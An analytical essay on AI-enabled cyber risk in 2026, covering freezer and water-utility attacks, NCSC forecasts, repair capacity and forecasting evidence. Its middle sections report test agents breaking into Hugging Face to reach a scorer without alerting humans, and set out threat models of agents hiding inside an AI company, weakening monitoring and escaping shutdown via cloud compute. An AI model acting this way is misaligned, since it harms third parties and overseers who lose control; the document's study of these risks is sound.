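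Crude disruption is far easier, as two waves of attacks on supermarket freezers showed. In October 2026, attackers set fridges and freezers in hundreds of European supermarkets to defrost, according to *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets* (Arghire, 2026). The Paris prosecutor's office counted around 700 victims. Three weeks later, a second wave hit more than 50 shops in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and some in Sweden, according to *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026).

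The second wave spoiled tons of food and cost millions of dollars, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Attacks of this size are far from catastrophic. If each wave cost $5 million, it would take 200 of them to reach California's $1 billion threshold.

The attackers did not need AI. The NCSC's Richard Horne said the French fridges were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords", and an executive at the security company Darktrace said nobody had used a zero-day. An AI agent could have helped find and work through hundreds of devices. But as of early November, nobody had identified the attackers or claimed responsibility, so any role for AI is a guess.

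The attacks on American water utilities had more serious effects. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported in July that some utilities had told customers to boil their water and had switched to manual operation. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems that month, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported that the suspects were groups linked to Iran, though the attribution was uncertain.

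There is better evidence of AI use in a related campaign. On 19 August the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes them as calling this "an active threat" rather than a theoretical risk. The water, energy and agriculture industries all use such controllers. The warning shows that attackers have used AI against operational technology, but not that those behind July's water attacks did.

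If a default password is enough to get in, a cheap model does little to make any one attack easier, but it could let the same attacker reach many more sites. However, few people stand to gain from spoiling food or disrupting a small town's water, which may explain why equipment this exposed went undisturbed for so long.

### The forecast for 2028

The NCSC considers a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028, by which it means a chance of roughly 80 to 90%. The headline of its press release *Cyber chief* leaves out the odds and describes the country as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

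The agency's confidence is less clear for Horne's broader forecast in June that attackers would use AI at scale against known flaws in ageing infrastructure. ITPro reported this as "highly likely", but *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives it as "likely", which means a probability of 55 to 75%. The difference matters because this forecast concerns many attacks rather than one.

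Neither is a forecast of catastrophe. An attack that uses AI-powered malware can fail, and an attack can lock up an operator's office computers without cutting the power. ABC News reported that the NCSC expects AI to expand existing tactics more than it uncovers new kinds of flaw.

The NCSC judged that China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and that it highly likely has the intent to do so. This is more worrying, but a state may prepare an attack for a war that never comes. In December 2025 an attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. The attack failed, so causing a blackout is evidently difficult even for a capable state that intends to.

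### Blowback, repair and recovery

Self-spreading attacks often hurt the people who release them. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and Russia has not released a worm since. Conficker, a worm a criminal group released in 2008, infected about 10 million computers and attracted so much attention that the group never used it for a major attack. Spreading widely is also a poor way to make money. WannaCry's payment accounts received only about $250,000, while North Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange.

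These are good reasons for states and gangs to hold back. They are much weaker for someone who wants to show off or cause destruction, and cheap models would enable more people of that kind to launch such attacks. Self-interest also does not prevent accidents. Marcus Hutchins suspects from flaws in WannaCry's code that it escaped before its makers were ready to release it. Much of NotPetya's damage may also have been accidental.

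Another objection is that people usually repair outages quickly. When someone raised the temperature of an Athens butcher's refrigeration unit in November, a technician regained control in two hours and the meat was unharmed. The water utilities had staff who could run their systems by hand. Recovery is harder when an attack destroys data, and NotPetya left many computers difficult or impossible to restore. Even then, an organisation with good backups and spare machines can rebuild.

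Recovery also limits the loss to the wider economy, because customers go elsewhere or wait. Roughly,

loss = daily output × days stopped × share that nobody makes up.

Adding up every victim's lost revenue can exaggerate the economic damage of a disaster. If a manufacturer that produces $10 million of goods a day stops for 20 days, it loses $200 million of output. But if rivals and later sales make up 70% of that output, the economy loses $60 million.

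The objection depends on the rivals still working and the repair team being free. If the same attack also stops the manufacturer's rivals, so that others make up only 20%, the loss from this one company's closure rises to $160 million. If the company also has to wait for specialists and stays closed for 40 days, the loss is $320 million, more than five times the original figure, although the break-in was no worse. These figures are invented, but they show how an overload could be catastrophic even if every attack in it were ordinary.

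### When many victims need help at once

Victims of different attacks often call on the same people. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases (nearly one a day) and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. ABC News reported that after the second freezer attack, an NCSC team worked through the night to contact organisations with exposed equipment.

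Frontier Model Forum warns that fully autonomous attacks could run continuously against many targets at once and overwhelm human defenders. Its members have not settled how to compare a small gain for a great many novices with a large gain for one dangerous attacker. Repair capacity is one way to make that comparison. While responders keep up,

organisations down at once = new victims per day × days to repair each.

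If ten organisations are attacked each day and each takes 15 days to repair, 150 are down at any time. Suppose responders can finish at most 12 repairs a day. An increase from 10 victims a day to 12 causes little trouble. If the number doubles to 20, however, the queue grows by eight a day and reaches 240 after a month. A new victim then waits 20 days for work to start and is down for 35 days instead of 15, so doubling the attacks has much more than doubled the harm.

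The 30 to 100% rise in breaches that response companies reported this autumn could therefore be manageable or very serious, depending on how much spare capacity those companies had. Small organisations would probably run into trouble first. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky call for hands-on help for smaller water systems, while asking large utilities to strengthen their own defences. Such help runs short when everyone needs it in the same week.

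Responders can help hospitals before shops, governments can lend staff, and many victims can restore simple systems themselves, so the queue for help does not have to grow until everything collapses. AI may also speed up the work. But responders can prepare for this only if they know their limits beforehand, and staff who can run one water plant by hand cannot run three at once.

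## Whether the machine's own behaviour is the smaller danger

The seventh premise ranks misuse above misalignment as a danger, but a hospital waiting for a repair team is no better off if an agent broke in unasked than if a criminal sent it. Machines are probably not malicious, as defenders of this ranking often argue, but that does not answer the worry about misalignment.

### Malice, misuse, misalignment and accident

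Suppose an AI agent destroys a hospital's patient records. If a criminal told it to, that is misuse. It is also malice if the criminal wanted to hurt the hospital. Misuse does not require malice, since a teenager might tell an agent to delete the records just to see whether it works. In misalignment, nobody asked for the destruction. The managers might have told the agent to cut storage costs, and it deleted the records because that was the surest way. The loss is an accident if the agent followed its instructions but a technician had connected it to the live records instead of a test copy.

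Showing that a machine has no malice doesn't rule out harm from misuse, misalignment or accident, because none of these requires the machine to be malicious. The patients lost their records even though the cost-cutting agent bore them no ill will. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains July's break-in in the same way: companies train agents to succeed at tasks, and the agents acquire goals based on success, which they sometimes pursue in ways nobody intended.

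### The July break-in as a test case

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also got into part of OpenAI's own research network, but customer data were unaffected. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", so this was not a case of misuse.

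In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 60% of the agents aimed mainly to understand or get access to the scoring system, and about 30% aimed mainly to get solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. The agents had already found a way to cheat but had wrongly concluded that the scorer would catch them. The attack did not improve their scores.

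The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. Some questioned whether the attack was ethical, and one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of these transcripts and did not check the classification of motives closely, so the percentages are approximate.

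Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Some experts object to calling any of this rogue behaviour. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, calls the episode negligence.

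Both may be right, but Misra's point does not make misalignment a smaller danger. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs, which then reinforced it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an agent that would attack another company for clues about a test, and training that produces behaviour its designers did not want is a normal cause of misalignment.

Guerrero-Saade's objection matters more in practice. If the cause was negligence, a careful operator could have prevented the attack, and the danger should shrink as companies learn. However, researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI also expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Many of the people running those models will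 be less careful than OpenAI, and few will have a comparable staff.

### Reasons to put misuse first

People are already using AI to attack governments and companies, and misaligned agents have so far done much less damage. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed autonomous attacks by their models, but *What are the top threats posed by AI* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that developers had removed safeguards in all of these incidents to test the models' limits. These incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

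Human attackers also choose their victims and learn from failure. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some malicious users switched to open models after Claude's safeguards obstructed them (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). The agents in July were persistent too, but harming Hugging Face was not their goal. A criminal who wants a ransom has a reason to look for whatever the victim can least do without.

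Another argument is that extreme scenarios distract from these threats. Two security specialists named Robert Lee now work at Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, and both have called for more attention to existing weaknesses. Robert M. Lee, the company's chief executive, warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that adversaries are already operating inside industrial environments and that security there lags behind the adoption of AI.

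Rob T. Lee (2026) criticises extreme scenarios in *Secure What Is Already Here*, where he wants to bring the debate "down from Skynet versus curing cancer" and back to present work. He was then at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and Dragos (2026) announced his appointment as chief AI officer in November. He complains that when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others briefed US senators on AI's dangers in September, nobody from cybersecurity or incident response was in the room. Senators have limited time, so such a briefing can take attention from present work. Lee still thinks the extreme scenarios deserve investigation.

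Lee also asks who is emptying their retirement account, as a test of whether people believe there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, a figure Hinton has called "not unreasonable". This is a poor test, because someone who believed the figure would still see a 90% chance of needing the money.

*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) makes the argument from history, claiming that warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s helped to distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism. If so, speculative dangers can draw attention away from observed ones, with grave consequences. Yet the attacks of 11 September 2001 were far deadlier than any earlier terrorist attack, so the example also counts against ranking dangers by the harm they have already done.

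Other sceptics include experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), who say that established security controls and policy choices can largely contain the threat from agents. In the opinion piece *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) is more concerned about people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill" others. That fear extends well beyond hacking, and a government could oppress people with a model that followed its instructions exactly.

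### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent person to take July's break-in as a warning of something much worse. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he worried a swarm of agents could, within 6 to 12 months, be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

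Amodei called this a worry, though much of the coverage treated it as a forecast. It depends on a swarm having greater abilities than July's and about the same degree of misalignment. He expects greater abilities because he thinks AI progress has sped up drastically since around the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its own successors. As evidence that the misalignment is not confined to OpenAI, he cites similar but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

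The argument therefore depends on whether developers can make agents better behaved as quickly as they make them more capable. OpenAI says it has isolated the model's weights, tightened its test environments and spent much more on monitoring agents' reasoning. If these measures work, the next swarm will be more capable but less misaligned or better contained. Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so it may be clear soon whether developers have kept up.

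Security professionals mostly doubted the scale of the scenario. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee said a traditional botnet costs little to run once attackers have hijacked the devices, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because a developer can cut off a commercial model and whoever runs an open one has to pay for the computing.

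That limit is real, at least for now, because Kimi K3 is far too large to copy itself onto a hijacked home router. But an agent might arrange to run on a cloud company's machines, Anthony Aguirre told the Associated Press in the story ABC News carried. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technologies. The agent's developer could not then switch it off, and the cloud company might not know it was there. Lee's limit would hold only as long as agents could not pay for computing or steal it.

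A swarm would not have to take over the entire internet to do enormous harm. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software suppliers would be enough for a global effect. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company had a similar effect, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Dhamani's objection is therefore strong against the scenario as Amodei worded it, but much weaker against the claim that a swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

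### Researchers who fear a larger loss of control

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, found over a thousand agents cooperating for days, some of them giving up their own chance of success to help the others. Cotra had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) judges the incident to be more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal view, not a finding of the investigation.

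Cotra argues that another jump of the same size in agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make them try hard to keep running secretly inside an AI company. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of this within about six months of the incident report, or by roughly February 2027. In this scenario, the hidden agents could then influence the company's next models and weaken its monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, they could gradually gain control of the company, at a time when governments and armed forces might depend on its systems.

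Agents that can take the first step may not take it, and each later step also requires people to miss what is happening. The events of July give some reason to think people might. OpenAI staff noticed early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the company's leaders did not understand their significance, and the security team did not uncover the full activity until 19 July. These agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Cotra worries that agents more inclined to deceive people would be much harder to catch.

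Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or an expected loss of about 80 million lives a year. No estimate of the harm from cybercrime is close to that. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure has to rank loss of control first, unless they think most of the extinction risk comes from people using AI to kill.

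Other experts don't accept it. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that he had yet to see a compelling account of how an extinction could happen. He also said that shortages of chips and data centres limit how quickly models can improve. Peter Slattery of MIT takes the danger seriously but sees great uncertainty about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. Hubinger's estimate also covers every way in which AI might cause extinction, while the seventh premise is about cyber danger. To compare that estimate fairly with the danger from misuse, we would also have to count the deliberate use of AI to make biological weapons as misuse.

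### How likely a disaster would have to be

Within cyber danger alone, it is possible to work out how likely a disaster caused by misaligned agents would have to be to match the harm from misuse:

break-even yearly chance = yearly loss from misuse ÷ loss from one disaster.

Amodei's "hundreds of billions" could mean, for example, $300 billion. A disaster of that size with only about a 0.3% chance of happening each year would cost an average of about $900 million a year, close to the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. If AI-enabled crime grew to cost $10 billion a year, the disaster's yearly chance would have to be about 3.3% to match it.

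Nobody can say with confidence whether the true chance is above or below these figures. Dhamani would presumably put it well below 0.3%, and Amodei might put it above 3.3%. The calculation also leaves out disasters that people cause on purpose, such as a criminal or a state directing a swarm to do what Amodei fears it might do unasked.

The seventh premise is therefore well supported if it means that human attackers cause more harm today. It is unproven as a claim about expected harm over the next few years, because which danger is larger depends on a probability that the evidence does not establish.

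### When a person and an agent are both to blame

The comparison also assumes that each incident has one cause. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, fears that next time "vague instructions" might lead a swarm to attack hospitals. If the person who gave those instructions wanted to harm a different target, the attack would be both misuse and misalignment.

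Suppose a criminal uses an agent to attack one company, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and spreads to 40 others. Stopping the criminal would have saved all 41 victims, and keeping the agent within its instructions would have saved 40. Since those 40 can be attributed to both the criminal and the agent's own behaviour, any division of the victims between the two causes is arbitrary.

Cheap access could make such cases common. Novices are the least able to steer an agent and have the most reason to leave the details to it. The attacker in Argentina, for example, named a healthcare organisation and let the model find a way in. An open-weight agent also has no developer monitoring it who could shut it down when it goes too far.

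A military cyber agent could escape its makers' control in a similar way. This case is hypothetical, but military use would create the conditions that OpenAI blamed for July's incident. The armed forces would remove the safeguards against hacking because the agent's purpose would be to hack. They would give it difficult objectives, some perhaps impossible, and plenty of computing power to pursue them. Its operators might also be unable to supervise it closely inside an enemy's network, since frequent contact could reveal it.

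Secrecy would make a failure harder to correct. OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' transcripts, which an army is unlikely to do. If an agent spread as far beyond its target as the NotPetya worm did, the countries it hit would probably hold its makers responsible and might not believe the attack was unintended. A misaligned weapon could start a conflict between states even if the direct damage were modest.

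### Remedies that help with both dangers

Much of the practical work against the two dangers is the same. A hospital that installs fixes quickly, limits what each account can reach and watches for intruders is harder to break into, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent acting on its own. At an AI company, tighter control over model weights makes it harder for criminals to steal them and for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. Hospitals and AI companies can spend money on these measures without first settling the seventh premise.

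In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices determine both risks. Misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds, and loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model and whether it is willing to hold the model back. This describes closed models well but open ones less well, because a developer cannot enforce its safeguards on people who have downloaded the model, even if careful training makes the model less likely to misbehave unprompted.

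Other measures help with only one danger. Arrests and account bans deter criminals but not a misaligned agent. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something nobody asked for, but also more useful to a criminal. To resist misuse, a model has to disobey some of its users, and its developer then has to make sure that it disobeys only those who would misuse it.

### Remedies that conflict

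Testing for misuse helped to cause July's break-in. OpenAI wanted to find out how dangerous its models might be and what safeguards they would need, so it gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have and tasks that required them to hack. Testers can't stop weakening safeguards, because if a model refuses every request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. It would be safer to isolate such tests much more thoroughly, but that makes them slower and more expensive.

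Keeping powerful models inside a few companies denies criminals easy access, but it did not protect Hugging Face in the July attack. The main model behind that attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem. METR's investigators could not query the model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the investigation.

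Concentration also gives a few executives a great deal of power. Amodei named AI companies as a source of risk in January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down.

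Under Amodei's plan, every leading developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. These evaluators could look for weak safeguards and misaligned agents at the same time, but their independence depends on who sets the terms. In the July investigation, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators were free to say whether it had removed anything important.

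Slowing down also has a drawback. If closed developers pause for six months to work on alignment and open-weight developers carry on, the open-weight models' lag of four to seven months could almost disappear. Criminals would not necessarily get a given ability any sooner, but defenders would lose the advantage of having a better model first. Amodei's proposal for coordination with China would address this if it worked, since the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. He expects it to be difficult, partly because each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

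## What would count as evidence of rapid weaponisation

Nobody knows yet how quickly people will turn AI models into weapons, but governments already have to decide whether to restrict open models, slow down closed ones or spend more on defence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. It helps to decide beforehand which observations should change a government's mind.

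### Observations that would raise or lower confidence

An observation is strong evidence of rapid weaponisation if it is much more likely when weaponisation is rapid than when it is slow. Suppose "rapid" means that cheap models at least double the number of successful attacks within a year, and "slow" means that they add few. If a model then set another record for attacking a simulated network that nobody was monitoring, this would be weak evidence, because we would expect it either way. The observations in this table would be more informative, though the dates and thresholds are matters of judgement.

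| Premise | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can carry out serious attacks with little expert help | Novices use a model to take over a network like Zero Energy from outside, against an alert security team | The best models keep failing against alert teams throughout 2027 |
| 2. Running them costs far less than the expertise they replace | Records seized from criminals show a few hundred dollars per real break-in, including people's time | The records show that failed attempts and human checking cost more than an expert would |
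| 3. The ability soon reaches models without enforceable safeguards | A downloadable model takes over Zero Energy by September 2027 | No downloadable model does so by the end of 2027 |
| 4. Enough people will use it | Groups with no record of skilled attacks break into well-run organisations | AI's share of attacks rises but the total number of attacks does not |
| 5. Defenders cannot close the gaps in time | The time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack falls faster than the time owners take to install fixes | Attempts multiply while successful break-ins stay flat |
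| 6. The harm could be catastrophic | One AI-enabled attack costs over $1 billion, or insured losses double in a year | Insured losses stay flat through a year in which anyone can download strong models |

A model's success in a test is stronger evidence about the premise on ability than a failure is. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Testers may also stop a model too early. Confidence in the premise should therefore fall substantially only if several models fail repeatedly with generous budgets.

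The premise about spread is the easiest to test, because AISI can run any downloadable model on the same range. The September date allows open models to trail GPT-6.2 Astra by ten months, and the NCSC expects them to reach that level during 2027. The premise is about what attackers can get, so it will have failed even if open models miss the date only because Chinese developers stop publishing their best ones.

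To test the premise about use, investigators need to define a "well-run" organisation before an attack, because almost any victim looks careless afterwards. The British government's basic security standards would be an adequate definition. This autumn's attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, so one novice's break-in at an organisation that met those standards could be more informative than a hundred at organisations with default passwords.

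According to Martin, the NCSC said in its November review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency added that defenders have to invest to realise this advantage. If the NCSC is right and defenders do invest, successful break-ins should eventually level off even as attempts keep rising.

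### Why a rising count is weak evidence

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how smaller wars might increase catastrophic terrorism, partly through AI. It divides expected harm into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are, and finds better support for an increase in the success rate than for increases in attempts or severity. Counts of cyber incidents often combine attempts with successes and ignore severity, so they can't show which of the three has changed.

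They also depend on what victims notice and report:

reports = attacks × share noticed × share of those reported × reports per attack.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year. Victims notice 30% of them and report half of those, once each, which makes 150 reports. The next year there are again 1,000 attacks, but better monitoring raises the share noticed to 40%, and a new legal duty raises the share reported to 75%. Attackers also hit more shared suppliers, so each reported attack produces two reports on average. That makes 600 reports, four times as many as the year before, from the same number of attacks.

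These numbers are invented, but the changes are all plausible. For example, Japan's sharp rise in October may be partly due to many customers reporting the same breach.

A count of breaches may also include attacks that no person ordered. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents built by four AI companies have broken into hundreds of business and government systems this year. Those breaches are important evidence about the danger from misaligned models, but they don't show that people are weaponising models.

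Many of the counts come from companies that also sell protection, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies that rehearse catastrophes and brief Congress on them. Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile, but argues that such scenarios use fear to promote policies that benefit whoever presents them, and that journalists then treat the scenarios as evidence of a threat. An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to give more weight to figures from people who would lose money if they were wrong, such as insurers, though it doesn't make a warning false.

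The industry in which incidents occur also matters. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, suffered a major security incident in late October, but Lambert cautioned that cryptocurrency companies have been hacked so often for so long that they are a poor guide to whether new flaws are causing new harm. Incidents in an industry with few earlier breaches would be clearer evidence.

### Why quiet is weak evidence too

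A spy who copies files and leaves may go unnoticed for years. States also have a reason to save their best zero-days, because using one gives the victim a chance to find the flaw and get it fixed. If AI let a state double its stock of zero-days, outsiders might see no change until a war began.

Even attackers in a hurry need time to set up their tools, and officials need more time to detect and describe their attacks. When Lambert saw little change in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the NCSC's "marked rise" had probably already begun, but the evidence only became public in late November.

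A year without a rare disaster is very weak evidence that the risk has not risen. If AI raised the yearly chance of a hugely destructive worm from 4% to 15%, the chance of a year without one would fall only from 96% to 85%. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the risk had risen this much would still think it 47% likely after a year without such a worm.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It argues that current risk analysis is weak mainly because analysts can't assign probabilities to large-scale harms that nobody has anticipated. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This could reveal a danger that incident data would miss, but analysts would still need to estimate a scenario's probability before comparing it with a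 year in which losses didn't rise.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks rapid and slow weaponisation are equally likely, and reported attacks then rise fourfold in a year. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the rise if rapid ÷ chance of the rise if slow).

If the analyst gives such a rise a 60% chance under rapid weaponisation and a 10% chance under slow weaponisation, seeing one moves the odds of rapid weaponisation from 1:1 to 6:1. That is a probability of about 86%, which looks like a strong result.

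But the analyst has assumed that victims are no better at noticing attacks than they were a year earlier. If monitoring has greatly improved, reports could easily rise fourfold even under slow weaponisation. Suppose the chance of the rise is then 80% if weaponisation is rapid and 50% if it is slow. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that monitoring has improved should average the chances of the rise across the two cases.

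| Has monitoring improved? | Chance of the rise if rapid | Chance of the rise if slow | Updated probability of rapid weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Unknown, with a 50% chance | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Yes | 80% | 50% | 62% |

The same fourfold rise therefore moves the analyst from 50% to 86% in one case, but only to 62% in the case where monitoring had improved. Someone who started at 20% and knew monitoring had improved would end at 29% and still think rapid weaponisation was unlikely.

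A second kind of evidence can matter more than a larger count. Suppose insured losses stay flat in the same year, and the chance of this is 20% if weaponisation is rapid and 60% if it is slow. Flat losses then divide the odds of rapid weaponisation by three, so the estimate of the analyst at 62% falls to 35%. But if claims take more than a year to appear, flat losses might have a 50% chance even under rapid weaponisation, and the estimate falls only to 57%.

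All these probabilities are invented. The calculation also treats reports and losses as independent evidence, but they aren't fully independent, because a victim who never notices an attack neither reports it nor claims for it. The calculation still shows how two people can accept the same count and reach different conclusions because they disagree about how much monitoring has improved. They could settle that disagreement by measuring the improvement.

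### The pre-mortem on a first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out which decisions led to it. In October 2026, Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI. In it, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine predictions that they describe as falsifiable.

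Casper told Pazzanese that an event is "major" if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. It hopes to help prevent the first attack or, failing that, to speed up informed discussion afterwards to prevent more.

The thresholds are clear enough to test, but it is harder to say whether a cyberattack counts as "terrorism". NotPetya did about ten times the required damage, but a state launched it, and many people would call it an act of war or sabotage. A ransomware gang that caused $1 billion of damage would have acted for money. Investigators might also take months to identify the attackers, and until then nobody could say whether the event counted.

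In the interview, Casper made two predictions that cover cyberattacks. One is that a very harmful event would probably involve biological, chemical or cyber weapons. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, but it covers most of what AI companies and government institutes already test for, so we would learn little if it came true.

Casper also predicts that the attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This is hard to test because "poorly safeguarded" has no fixed meaning. Once terrorists have used a closed model to cause a disaster, almost everyone will call its safeguards poor. AISI had also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested up to October 2025, so a strict judge could already call every closed model poorly safeguarded. Researchers could fix this by setting a standard beforehand, such as the number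 of hours an expert needs to get past the safeguards. Investigators would also need to know which model the attackers used, and an open model running on a private machine leaves no records with its developer.

All nine predictions concern how the first major attack may happen. They can't be proved wrong until that attack happens, so they are a poor guide to how fast weaponisation is progressing. They will be more useful afterwards, when people disagree about whether to blame open release, weak safeguards or something else.

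*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a calmer forecast. It predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and it ranks propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The two papers could both be right, because a gradual trend can include one terrible attack. CSIS does not rule out such an attack, and the Belfer group does not say when to expect one.

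### How earlier forecasts have done

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment is the best official forecast to check against later events because most of its judgements use a term for how likely they are. British analysts use "almost certain" for a chance of at least 95%, "highly likely" for 80 to 90%, "realistic possibility" for 40 to 50% and "unlikely" for 25 to 35%.

| NCSC forecast to 2027 | Stated odds | Position in December 2026 |
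|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers exploit known flaws, and attacks on unpatched systems increase | Almost certain | Correct |
| AI-enabled intrusion tools reach more kinds of attacker | Highly likely | Correct |
| Skilled criminals work on getting round safeguards so as to sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely | Partly correct, since illegal resellers offer access to models |
| The time from disclosure to exploitation shrinks further | Almost certain | No consistent public measurement |
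| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if protection lags | Realistic possibility | No agreed baseline |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Wrong on a broad reading |

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. With the middle of each range as the probability, the two correct forecasts score about 0.001 and 0.02. The forecast about automation scores 0.49 if July's break-in at Hugging Face counts as a fully automated advanced attack. If only attacks that people ordered count, it arguably hasn't happened yet, since people still choose the targets and supervise. The score would then be 0.09 if nothing changed before the deadline.

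The average of the three is 0.17 on the broad reading and 0.04 on the narrow one, both better than guessing. But the two successes were fairly easy, because the NCSC already thought in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly using AI to research flaws and develop exploits, and it was predicting more of the same. Accuracy mattered most in the automation forecast, because there the NCSC told organisations that skilled people would have to stay involved. Still, a forecaster who gives events a 30% chance should see about three in ten of them happen, so one miss isn't proof of poor judgement.

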